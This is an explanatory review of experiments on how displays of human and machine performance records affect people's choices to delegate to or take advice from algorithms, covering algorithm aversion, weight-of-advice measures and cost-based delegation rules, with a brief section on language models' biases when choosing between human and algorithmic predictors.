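# How displays of human and machine performance affect the decision to delegate

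## What is being decided, and what can a screen show about past performance?

People with a task to do can often do it themselves, give it to someone else or give it to a machine. An admissions officer can forecast how well each applicant will do, or use a statistical model's forecasts. A radiographer can read a scan alone or with a program that marks possible tumours. "Machine" here means any algorithm, statistical model or AI system that could do the task or advise on it. Before choosing, people often see some record of how each option has performed, such as an accuracy figure or a list of past forecasts beside the true outcomes. Since at least the 1990s psychologists, and later economists and computer scientists, have run experiments on how such records change what people choose. Designers of the screens people use to oversee AI systems now face the same question.

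Some of the apparent disagreement among these experiments arises because they put different choices to their participants, so the choices need separating first.

### Handing over, taking advice, trusting

A woman who drives to work with a navigation app delegates the choice of route if she decides before setting out to follow whatever route the app gives, without revising it. If she instead looks at the app's route, weighs it against her own hunch about the traffic, and then makes the final choice herself, she is taking advice. This example is adapted from one that *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses to introduce the subject.

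Dietvorst and colleagues tested a strict form of delegation, in which participants chose whether their own forecasts or a model's would determine their bonuses for all ten upcoming rounds. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, mostly studied advice-taking, where people made an estimate, saw a number from an adviser, and estimated again. The difference between delegating and taking advice matters even when the algorithm is the same. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, offered some participants in a pricing game an algorithm that would set every price for them, and others the same algorithm with prices they could overwrite. Participants chose the algorithm more often when they could overwrite its prices.

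As a middle option, a person can hand the task over and then check the result. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this by counting the effort of checking and the further effort of redoing the work when the check finds an error. In that model, a small change in the worker's or the machine's ability can abruptly switch the worker from doing the task alone to delegating with checks, or from delegating with checks to delegating without them.

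Outside the laboratory, people who delegate hand over more than the answer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition. The experiments involve little of this, and the stake is typically a bonus of a few dollars. Taking advice also leaves people less in charge than it sounds. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that suggestions from an AI system can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval.

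Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that the machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose, whereas reliance is how far people actually follow the machine. The driver may say that she trusts the app and still turn off at her usual junction. In a strange city she may distrust it and follow it anyway because she has nothing better. Some studies find that trust and reliance move together, but *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites others in which what people reported about an aid did not match how they used it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 empirical studies, warn that high trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI when they should. A display can therefore raise those ratings without improving anyone's decisions.

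### When handing over is the right choice

To call a choice good or bad, researchers need a benchmark. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army, give the general form: a rational decision-maker relies on an automated aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. If errors are all that is at stake, this becomes a comparison of two products. Delegate when

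machine's error rate × cost of a machine error < human's error rate × cost of a human error.

Suppose the driver picks a bad route on 10% of mornings and each mistake loses her 100 seconds. On average she loses 10 seconds a morning. The app picks a bad route on only 6% of mornings, but each of its mistakes would lose her 200 seconds, for an average of 12 seconds a morning. She should therefore choose her own route, even though the app makes fewer errors. If each of the app's mistakes still lost her 200 seconds, its error rate would have to fall below 5% before she gained by delegating. A screen that showed 94% correct for the app and 90% for her would be accurate, but it would make the app look like the better choice.

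Many experiments avoid this problem by treating all errors as equally serious. Dietvorst and colleagues paid a dollar for each forecast that fell within five percentiles of the truth, and nothing for any other, however far off. In one of the experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, and the researchers told them that missing the soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious. Under rules like these, participants should delegate to the machine if it makes fewer errors than they do, and researchers can count any other choice as a mistake. This makes the experiments clean, but we can learn little from them about how people handle a machine whose errors are rarer but worse.

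The cost of a mistake can differ even between two answers from the same machine. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a classifier that flags days when the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. It uses illustrative prices of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert's review. If the expert never errs, a "safe" prediction should go to review once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 100, and a "warm" prediction once that chance exceeds 1 in 3.

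Reviewers also make mistakes, and the rule has to account for them. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time and a "safe" prediction has a 2% chance of being wrong. A miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 3, and the expert's time costs 1. Accepting the machine's answer then costs 0.02 × 100 = 2 on average, while review costs 1 + 0.05 × (0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 3), or about 1.25, so the expert should review it. If the machine's chance of error is only 1%, accepting its answer costs 1.00 on average and review costs about 1.20, so the machine should decide. Yu and colleagues present this comparison as standard in the field, but the numbers that go into it are hard to estimate.

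A price for using the machine enters in the same way. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, asked people to pick the winning shape of two for a £10 prize, with the option of paying an algorithm to pick for them. Since the winner was random, a person's own guesses were worth £5 on average. An algorithm with 90% accuracy and a £5 fee was worth £9 − £5 = £4 by the paper's arithmetic, so nobody out to maximise money should have hired it. (The experiment charged the fee only for correct picks, which makes it £4.50. The verdict is the same.)

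The averages also don't show whether a machine is better at some kinds of case and worse at others. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) therefore has the human compare expected losses category by category. The driver might then use the app on motorways and her own judgment in back streets. Averages don't show risk either. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes that one bad failure can outweigh many small gains, and that a cautious user will want strong evidence of safety before delegating. Such a user delegates less than would be justified by average losses alone, which need not be irrational.

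### What the experiments measure

Studies of delegation usually measure the share of participants who choose the machine. This share is easy to interpret, but a yes-or-no choice does not show how sure each participant was.

For advice-taking on numerical questions, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If the driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes, sees the app's estimate of 40, and settles on 33, the weight is (33 − 30) / (40 − 30) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the app, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate. The weight is undefined when the app's estimate equals her initial one, because the denominator is zero.

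People advised by other people typically give the advice a weight of about 0.3. When the adviser is roughly as good as they are, the best general policy is to average the two estimates, which means a weight of 0.5, so most people take too little advice. They should give a much better adviser's advice a weight above 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 when the description of the adviser suggested low, neutral and high quality. Even a brief description, which is a very crude performance record, affects how much advice people take.

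An average weight of 0.3 can mislead because, as Love and colleagues note, someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and fully adopts it the other 30% has that average without ever compromising. Logg and colleagues argue that the weight of advice and the choice to delegate measure somewhat different things, because people can endorse an adviser and then fail to act on the advice. A display that changes one may therefore not change the other.

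Neither measure shows whether following the machine was wise. For that, researchers count overreliance, which is following the machine when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is refusing it when it is right. Dzindolet and colleagues calculated them as two error rates: how often the person erred when the aid was wrong, and how often when the aid was right. Where the experiment also records a first answer, the informative cases are those in which person and machine disagreed at the start. In the driver's terms:

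| Her first choice | The app's route | Her final choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | good | good | correct reliance on the machine |
| bad | good | bad | underreliance |
| good | bad | good | correct reliance on herself |
| good | bad | bad | overreliance |

If a driver and the app both first chose the same jammed road, nobody can tell whether she followed the app or would have taken that road anyway. Raees and Papangelis report that older measures count such a case as overreliance and a newer family of measures excludes it, which is one reason rates from different studies do not match.

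These counts fit advice-taking better than delegation. A driver who hands every trip to an app that is wrong 6% of the time will follow all of its errors, and a trip-by-trip count would treat each one as overreliance. Yet delegating is still the best policy open to her if her own choices would lead to greater losses. Comparing expected losses is therefore a fairer test of an all-or-nothing choice. The same comparison can be used to score a screen by how close its users come to the choice with the lowest expected loss.

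### Two ways of choosing wrongly

A person who picks the worse performer may have misread the record or may have read it correctly and disregarded it. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, separate these. An appraisal error is a misjudgment of how well the human or the machine does: the driver believes that her routes are faster than the app's, and they aren't. In the other case she knows that the app does better and goes her own way all the same. Beck and colleagues call this an action error; it also goes by the name of intent error. (They list a third possibility, that the person never realises there is a choice, as when the driver does not know her phone can plan a route.)

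Displaying better figures can correct an appraisal error, but it does much less to correct an intent error, because the person has already judged performance correctly. To tell the two errors apart, an experimenter has to ask participants who they think performs better, as well as record whom they choose.

An intent error may not always be an error. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that people gave up some money to keep decisions for themselves, apparently knowingly, and concluded that people value choosing for its own sake. Someone who gives up a little money for the satisfaction of deciding may be getting what she wants. That defence is weaker when the losses fall on somebody else, such as an applicant or a patient.

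### What a screen can vary

Experiments on performance records change four main features of the display.

- Whose record it shows. Dietvorst and colleagues let participants see the model's results, their own, both or neither. The cost comparison needs both, since a 6% error rate means little without a human baseline, the human results to set it against.
- Whether the record is a summary or goes case by case. The driver could see "94% correct", or her last fifteen trips with the predicted time beside the actual one.
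- The order of events. The machine's mistakes may come early or late in the record, and its answer may appear before or after the person has committed to one. *Adapting to the algorithm*, for instance, relates the mistakes people met in their first twenty trials to how often they asked for the algorithm's help later.
- Which errors are visible, and how bad they look. Love and colleagues shaded the gap between each answer and the truth, so that a larger miss made a larger patch on the screen. Other displays mark an answer only as right or wrong, which makes a near miss look the same as a wild one.

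Designers do not fully control which errors a screen shows, because an error can appear only if someone learns the true outcome. A driver who takes the app's route finds out how long it took, but not how long her own route would have taken.

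## Does seeing a machine err make people stop choosing it?

Any machine that forecasts uncertain events will make some mistakes, and an honest record of its work will show them. In five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that many people who saw such mistakes chose not to rely on the machine, even when the same record showed that their own mistakes were larger. The researchers used the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing a human over a machine that performs better, especially after seeing the machine err. Several later experiments looked for the same reaction and did not find it, and their designs differ from the original in ways that probably matter.

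### The original five studies

In Study 1, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School played admissions officers. They read eight facts about each of a series of real MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the student's percentile for success among classmates. A statistical model based on past students' data also forecast these percentiles. The researchers told participants that the model was sophisticated and that "thoughtful analysts" had built it.

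Participants fell at random into four groups:

- The control group saw no results.
- The human group made 15 forecasts and saw after each one how the student had really done.
- The model group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students beside the true results.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw after each one both the model's forecast and the true result.

Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. Study 2 put all its participants in the model-and-human group and varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b were online, and participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers. After ten practice rounds, a single forecast determined the bonus. In Study 4, the researchers matched each participant with someone from Study 1. Participants saw the same results their match had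 seen (none in the control group), then chose between that person's forecasts and the model's.

| Study | Forecast | Alternative to the model | Participants | Model's average error | Human's average error | Saw the model win | Drop in share choosing the model (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA students | oneself | 361 | 23.1 | 26.7 | 61 of 90 | 41 points |
| 2 | MBA students | oneself | 206 | 22.6 | 29.1 | 165 of 206 | no comparison group |
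| 3a | airline passengers | oneself | 410 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 92 of 99 | 13 points |
| 3b | airline passengers | oneself | 1,036 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 232 of 257 | 16 points |
| 4 | MBA students | a stranger | 354 | 23.1 | 26.7 | 60 of 89 | 24 points |

The errors are average distances from the truth, in percentiles for students and in ranks for states, during the practice rounds of people who saw both records. The last column compares those people with people who never saw the model's results. It shows the largest drop in the share choosing the model that is consistent with the published test statistics and group sizes. The real drop is within a tenth of that figure if 30% to 70% of the people compared chose the model.

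Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both records (82%) saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. This cost them money. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own forecasts.

Some of these refusals were reasonable. About a third of the people who saw both records in Studies 1 and 4 saw the human outperform the model, which could happen by luck with only 15 students to predict. Among those who saw the model do better, the same back-calculation gives a drop of at most 33 points in Study 1, 10 in Study 3a, 12 in Study 3b and 17 in Study 4. The Study 3a drop is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.11). The effect is real, but its size varies a great deal, and it was smaller in the airline task, where the model's advantage was much larger.

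Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.63 among people who had seen both records. Confidence in their own forecasts was nearly the same in the two groups, at 2.70 and 2.66. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learned more from the model's mistakes than from their own larger ones. In their statistical analysis, lower confidence in the model accounted for part of the drop in how often people chose it, while confidence in the human accounted for no detectable part.

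The loss of confidence was partly justified. The control group in Study 1 guessed that 47% of the model's forecasts would land within five percentiles of the truth, but judging by the bonuses, only about 18% did. People who had seen both records guessed 37%, which was still too high. They guessed 32% for their own forecasts, while the control group guessed 37% and the true rate was about 14%. Seeing the records therefore corrected people's view of the model more than their view of themselves.

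Not everyone who turned the model down thought it was worse. In Study 3b, people who had seen both records expected an average error of 6.5 ranks from the model and 8.3 from themselves. Across all the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. Some refusals therefore look like intent errors rather than misreadings of the record.

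In Study 4, people were still less likely to choose the model after seeing it err, even though the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride alone does not explain the drop. The model was more popular overall than it had been against participants' own forecasts. Study 4 also weakens the claim that seeing human error has little effect on people, because it was the one study in which watching the human's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the human, from 3.11 in the control group to 2.79 in the human group. People may be slow to learn from their own mistakes in particular.

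### The expectation of perfection

The usual explanation for algorithm aversion starts with people's expectations. In 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people hold a "perfect automation schema", a preconception that machines perform perfectly or nearly so. People expect other people to make mistakes, so a machine's error surprises them much more than a person's. In this explanation, people also see a machine's error as a basic flaw that will recur, but assume that a person will learn.

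This reaction can be rational. Suppose the driver from the previous section thinks there is a 90% chance that her app is excellent and wrong on 1% of trips, and a 10% chance that it is badly made and wrong on 20%. She also has a friend who gives her directions, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that he is decent at it and wrong on 10% of trips, and a 10% chance that he is bad at it and wrong on 20%. She expects the app to be wrong on 2.9% of trips and the friend on 11%.

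Then the app and the friend each send her into a traffic jam on the first trip. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the app is badly made rises from 10% to 69%, while the chance that the friend is a poor guide rises only from 10% to 18%. She now expects the app to fail on 14% of trips and the friend on 12%, so she switches to the friend. The same mistake lowered her opinion of the app more because she had thought more highly of it. If the app is excellent, she will switch back after seeing a longer record.

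The data from the original studies only partly fit this account. People did expect too much of the model. In Study 3b, the control group thought it would place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. People who had seen both the model's record and their own estimated 16. But their estimates of their own performance were lower in about the same proportion, at 9 states compared with the control group's 17 (the actual number was 2), so on this measure they learned no more from the model's errors than from their own. In Study 3a, people who had seen both records did not report being disappointed. They rated the model's performance against their expectations at 3.1, on a scale where 3 is the midpoint between "much worse" and "much better". However, they gave that rating after making their choice and may have misremembered what they had expected.

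Dietvorst and colleagues also considered whether people choose a human because they want a perfect answer and think a human is more likely to give one, even if the model does better on average. In the airline studies, participants in every group the researchers asked thought the model was more likely to make a perfect forecast. Even among people in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than themselves to be perfect, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

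The idea that people learn and machines don't has more support. In Studies 2 to 4, participants rated the human better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. This was a poor reason to choose the human, because nobody received feedback during the paid forecasts, and the airline studies had only one paid forecast.

A later experiment measured people's expectations before they saw any errors. In *Algorithm aversion? On the influence of advice accuracy on trust in algorithmic advice* (2022), 389 people at a German university forecast demand for a product, received advice, and revised their forecasts. Some believed the advice came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a colleague. Those who stated an expectation thought the algorithm would miss by 8.5% on average and the colleague by 10.9%. If disappointed expectations drive aversion, the algorithm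 should have lost more influence when its advice was less accurate than people expected.

After inaccurate advice, the weight participants gave to the algorithm showed little sign of the sharper fall that the expectation of perfection predicts for a machine. When the advice missed by 10.7%, about as far as participants missed on their own, the weight they gave to the colleague's advice fell from 0.44 to 0.28 in the next round, while the weight they gave to the algorithm's advice barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41. When the advice missed by 15.1%, both weights fell to 0.28. The contrast at 10.7% is fragile, because its p-value is 0.050 and the analysis across all accuracy levels found no significant interaction between the source of the advice and its accuracy.

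At the 10.7% error level, participants reported less trust in the algorithm but kept using its advice. Their belief that the adviser was competent, honest and well-meaning fell by about 1.4 points out of 7 for the algorithm and 1.5 for the colleague. A screen designer who had measured only reported trust would have expected people to abandon both.

### Experiments that found no aversion

Logg and colleagues tested how people use advice when they have seen no record of the adviser's performance. Their findings are often set against the original studies, which tested something different. In one experiment, participants judged from a photograph how heavy a person was, and the advice was 163 pounds. They gave that figure a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Participants also gave more weight to advice they thought came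 from an algorithm when forecasting songs' chart positions and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues use the term "algorithm appreciation" for giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from a machine.

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average they wrongly predicted that people would prefer human advice. Logg and colleagues also point out that many authors cite the original paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, although it is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. Its control groups, who had seen no results, either preferred the model or were indifferent. Both papers can be right if people view machines favourably at first and less favourably once they see results.

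One group in the later work, 70 US national security professionals recruited by Logg and colleagues, gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who received the same algorithmic advice. The professionals had not seen the algorithm err, so hiding its errors would not have made them rely on it more.

Stronger evidence against aversion comes from experiments in which people saw the machine fail. In a laboratory in Mannheim, about a hundred students chose ten times whether a human fund manager or an algorithm would invest for them. In each session, the manager was the participant who scored highest on a test of financial literacy and numeracy. Between choices, the students watched the manager and the algorithm each make six decisions between a bond that paid €3 and a stock that paid either €5 or €1. Even an investor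 who knew the exact odds would have picked the lower payoff 30% of the time, so the students saw the algorithm make many losing decisions.

At equal fees, 56% of the students chose the algorithm at the start. The share dipped to 44% in the fourth and fifth rounds and rose to 63% in the last two. Each extra euro of past earnings made students about 3 percentage points more likely to choose whichever of the two had earned it. Losing decisions by the algorithm did not drive them away more than losing decisions by the manager did. When one charged a lower fee, more than 80% of students chose it. The dip could be a mild and temporary aversion to the algorithm, but the experiment was too small to detect departures from an even split much smaller than ten percentage points. It would very likely have detected an effect as large as the one in Study 1.

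In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had participants run a city's flood defences and forecast a river's water level. Participants lost money for every centimetre their forecast was off. One group got advice from an "algorithm" and the other got the same advice from an "expert". The first piece of advice was seriously wrong, and following it cost 30% of the starting budget. The next nine pieces were good.

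If people judge machines more harshly, the weight of advice should have fallen further in the algorithm group after that first round, but the two groups' changes differed by only 0.007. The comparison included only 84 people, so the margin of error is wide, at roughly −0.27 to +0.28, when the average weight of advice was about 0.36. The study could easily have missed a moderate aversion, and Leffrang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed one. Participants also saw each forecast beside the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave them reason to treat the bad first forecast as a fluke.

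In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a 2025 conference abstract, Schultze and Darrah argue that most advice-taking studies find either algorithm appreciation or no difference, and that the few reporting aversion have methodological problems. Aversion may be rare because few of these studies give people enough information to see that the algorithm is good but imperfect. Schultze and Darrah therefore preregistered a study designed to make aversion as likely as they could, and they found appreciation. The abstract reports no sample size or effect size, so the result is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the other advice-taking experiments described here.

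### What could reconcile the results

The findings conflict partly because the experiments make different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly compared people who had seen the model's results with people who had not. The flood and demand experiments showed everyone the results and compared reactions to a machine with reactions to a person. A large effect in the first comparison does not imply one in the second. For example, if people initially overrate a machine, an accurate record of its performance will lower the share who choose it, but the same would happen with an overrated human expert.

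The original studies contain some evidence that people treat machines more harshly, since seeing the human err did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human. But in three of the four relevant studies, the human errors were the participant's own. People already know roughly how they reason and how often they are wrong, so they may learn little from 15 more mistakes. The Mannheim students are a better test because both candidates were new to them, and they didn't appear to hold the machine to a stricter standard than the other person.

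An all-or-nothing choice can also turn a small change of opinion into a large change of behaviour. If 100 drivers all think the app is slightly better than they are, all 100 will delegate to it, but none will after a few visible errors lead them to think it is slightly worse. The average weight they give its advice, however, might fall only from 0.55 to 0.45. Something like this may have happened in Study 1, where participants in the control group had only 0.34 points more confidence in the model than in themselves, and this difference was absent among those who saw both records. The same loss of confidence might have produced only a small change in an advice-taking experiment.

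The all-or-nothing choice can't be the whole explanation, because the Mannheim students faced one too. But they could change their minds after every round, while participants in the original studies made one final choice. People who keep getting feedback can return to a machine that performs well, and in the flood experiment the algorithm's advice regained influence faster than the expert's.

People are less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is themselves rather than another person. Using the airline task and showing no performance record, Logg and colleagues randomly assigned people to choose between the algorithm and either another participant or themselves. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of those whose alternative was another participant and 66% of those whose alternative was themselves. People had about the same confidence in the algorithm in both cases, but more confidence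 in themselves than in another participant.

Study 2 of the original series also supports this. When a forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth was good enough to earn a dollar, fewer people chose the model than under the stricter payment rules. Their confidence in the model was no lower, but the easier standard made them more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). This implies that the definition of a correct answer on a screen can affect delegation even if the machine's errors look no different, because it changes how well people think they would do.

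Still, self-regard only adds to the effect, since Study 4 found that people chose the algorithm less after seeing it err even when the alternative was a stranger. Differences in prior expectations explain less than the theory suggests. In the flood experiment, people expected no more of the algorithm than of the expert, so its errors may not have been especially disappointing. But people in the demand experiment expected more of the algorithm, and a survey some weeks before the Mannheim experiment found that students on average expected algorithms to earn better returns than human managers. Neither experiment found that people lost faith in the algorithm faster than in the human.

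The kind of task may also matter, although none of these experiments varied it. Investors expect to lose sometimes, and a losing decision in a game with known odds is weak evidence of a lack of skill. Participants who forecast students' careers may have believed that a good enough model would get nearly every case right, before they saw it miss by an average of 23 percentiles. Testing this would require showing the same performance record in tasks that differ in how much luck people expect, and separately varying whether the alternative is the participant's own judgment and whether people delegate or take advice.

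The evidence so far suggests that seeing a machine's errors can make people less willing to delegate to it than seeing no record of its performance, especially when they choose only once and the alternative is their own judgment. The experiments that most directly tested the stronger claim, that people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake, gave it little support. However, several of them were small and could have missed a modest difference.

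### Language models choosing between a human and an algorithm

AI systems now make some of these choices too, when they pass part of a task to another program or to a person. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted the original bet for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In mid-2024, they first asked eight models to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

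The researchers then gave the same models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on one predictor. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better one in half the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have bet on each equally often. On forecasts of student performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. When the human was better, the smaller model of each pair typically had about a 68% chance of betting on the algorithm, and the larger model about 26%. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled both predictors as algorithms, so the labels had caused it.

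These models favoured humans when rating trust but algorithms when placing bets, even after the algorithm had been wrong half the time. Someone who had only asked them about trust would have predicted the opposite bets. The human studies gave no reason to expect ratings and bets to differ in this direction.

By January 2026, Bo and colleagues had repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much had changed. When the human was the better predictor, the smaller models now had about a 93% chance of betting correctly in a typical task, up from about 31%. The bets still leaned towards the algorithm, but the lean was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The ratings had shifted more than the bets. They were close to neutral on average, though the newer models rated the algorithm above the human more often than expected by chance. The ratings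 now favoured algorithms slightly more than the bets did, reversing the earlier gap.

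## Do people choose the better performer when both records are shown?

Most people preferred their own work to a better machine's in the experiments that come closest to showing them a simple total for each, such as 40 mistakes for the person and 20 for the machine. This suggests that people don't turn down better machines only because they misread the records. Misreading was a possible explanation in the original algorithm-aversion studies, where many participants had to work out the totals themselves from ten or fifteen forecasts set beside the true results. People followed the figures more closely when the choice affected somebody else's money or when their own work was not an option.

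### Turning down a machine that makes half as many errors

In a 1999 experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, college students and an automated aid made decisions on the same 200 trials. The researchers then told the students that the aid had made half as many errors as they had. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, 67% of the students still chose to ignore the aid's decisions.

Dzindolet and colleagues got a similar result in the same year with their photographs of a camouflaged soldier. Participants saw each of 200 photographs for about three-quarters of a second, said whether it contained a soldier, rated their confidence, and only then saw the answer of an automated "contrast detector". At the end, some learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Participants then chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count in ten trials picked at random. Each correct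 decision in those trials earned them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among those who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own decisions.

This choice cost students little. A student who errs on 20% of photographs and turns down a detector that errs on 10% loses one correct answer in ten on average, or 50 cents. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have made refusals less common. But they also argued that people with a lot at stake put in more effort and prefer to do the task themselves, citing Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so we don't know which prediction is right.

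The refusals came despite a good opinion of the machine. Before they started, participants predicted that the detector would make an average of 14 errors in 200 photographs. Others, who expected to see the previous participant's answers instead, predicted 46 errors from that person. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that the decision depends on how reliable people think the machine is compared with themselves, and that people tend to overrate themselves. People can therefore think well of a machine that outperforms them and still believe they are more reliable.

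Participants also explained their choices in writing. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. This could be an appraisal error if they doubted the figures or expected to do better in the trials that counted. Other explanations had little to do with accuracy. One student wrote that it seemed more "fair" for the coupons to depend on the student's own performance, a preference that better figures would not change.

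Some refusals seem to have been appraisal errors, because more feedback reduced them. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, three of the same researchers gave participants feedback on the detector's superior performance after each photograph, after all 200, or both. Dzindolet and colleagues report that fewer people then refused the detector.

### Learning one's own score

To compare themselves with a machine, people need to know how good they are, and often they have only a rough idea. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) studied what happens when people learn how good they are. In their online experiment, 754 people in the US played hiring managers. Each manager first looked at the results of 20 workers on two short tests and on a "job task" that combined the two kinds of exercise. The manager then saw the genders and test scores of 20 pairs of workers and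 hired the one from each pair who seemed likely to do better at the job task. Managers earned £2 if they had hired the better worker in one randomly drawn pair.

Finally, the managers could replace their own decisions with those of an algorithm. It used the same facts about each pair but was trained on the results of at least 200 workers. The algorithm hired the better worker 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the managers, so delegating was worth about 22p on average. Only 34% of managers delegated.

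In a second group, Dargnies and colleagues first told the managers how many of their 20 hires had been correct, and whether their own guess of this number had been too high, too low or about right. About 50% of these managers delegated. The share who made the better choice for themselves rose from 35% to 53%.

Neither group saw the algorithm's record. But a manager who learns that she got 11 out of 20 right, when tossing a coin would have got 10, can reasonably expect an algorithm built for the purpose to do better, so her own score gives her a reason to delegate. A third group saw the algorithm's formula instead of their own scores, and 32% of them delegated, about the same as in the first group. Showing managers their own scores increased delegation more than showing them the formula.

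Dargnies and colleagues attribute the effect to overconfidence, and the managers who had most overrated themselves did respond most strongly to the feedback. But I don't think overconfidence explains the whole effect.

On average, the managers guessed their own scores almost correctly, estimating 11.5 correct hires when they had made 11.2. The published regression also implies that feedback raised delegation by about 13 percentage points among managers who had guessed their score exactly, even though it told them only that their guess was right. Managers may find it harder to dismiss a confirmed score of 11 out of 20 than one they only suspected.

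Feedback on their own work can also make people use a machine less. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, asked 288 students at Osaka University to forecast stock prices. For each stock, students saw a graph of twelve months of prices and forecast the price 30 days after the last one shown. They later saw an algorithm's forecast and gave a final answer. In one task they had to choose either their own forecast or the algorithm's, and in the other they could give any number.

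About half the students worked with a good algorithm and the rest with a bad one. The researchers told them that the good algorithm's forecasts missed by 4.9% on average and the bad one's by 18.4%. Some students began at once. Others first made ten practice forecasts and learned how far off they had been, which was about 8% on average. A third group did the same and also saw how the algorithm had done on the same ten stocks. The table shows the average weight that students gave to the algorithm's forecast. When they had to pick one of the two forecasts, the weight is the share of times they picked the algorithm's.

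| What students knew | Good algorithm, pick one | Good algorithm, any number | Bad algorithm, pick one | Bad algorithm, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's average error | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus their own practice results | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| The same, plus the algorithm's practice results | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Students who knew only the algorithm's average error hardly distinguished the good algorithm from the bad one. When they could enter any number, they moved about halfway towards the algorithm's forecast in both cases, although the bad algorithm's errors were nearly four times as large. People who don't know that an average error of 8% is achievable may not recognise 18.4% as high. Once students had seen their own results, they gave the bad algorithm less than half the weight they gave the good one. This is strong evidence for showing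 a human baseline next to a machine's accuracy figure.

Practice also made students less likely to pick the good algorithm. The share who did fell from 62% to 48%, even though they now had evidence that it was better than they were. Tse and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, but they also offer a milder explanation: students forecast better than they had expected to, so the practice results raised their opinion of themselves. Picking the good algorithm only half the time did little harm to their accuracy. Their final forecasts missed by 6.1% on average, compared with 6.8% for their first ones. Among students who had also seen the algorithm's practice results, the final forecasts were about as accurate as the algorithm's.

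The bad algorithm did more harm, because students who knew that its errors were more than twice as large as their own still picked it 20% of the time. This raised their average error from 6.6% to 7.8% and cost them roughly 75 yen out of a possible 1,200. The instructions described the students as financial advisers whose company had built the algorithm, which might have made them defer to it, but Tse and colleagues found much the same behaviour in nearly every group without this description. Some students may have picked the bad algorithm when its forecast looked plausible.

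Choosing case by case can still be more accurate than always using the better overall performer when person and machine are good at different things. Suppose the driver from the first section chooses the best route on 95% of trips in her own district and 55% of trips elsewhere, and makes half her trips in each. She is right 75% of the time overall, while her app is right 80% of the time both in her district and elsewhere. Based on the totals, she should hand over every trip, which would get her the best route 80% of the time. Keeping the local trips and handing over only the others would raise that to 87.5%. To do this, she needs separate scores for the two kinds of trip, or an estimate for each trip of whether she or the app is more likely to be right.

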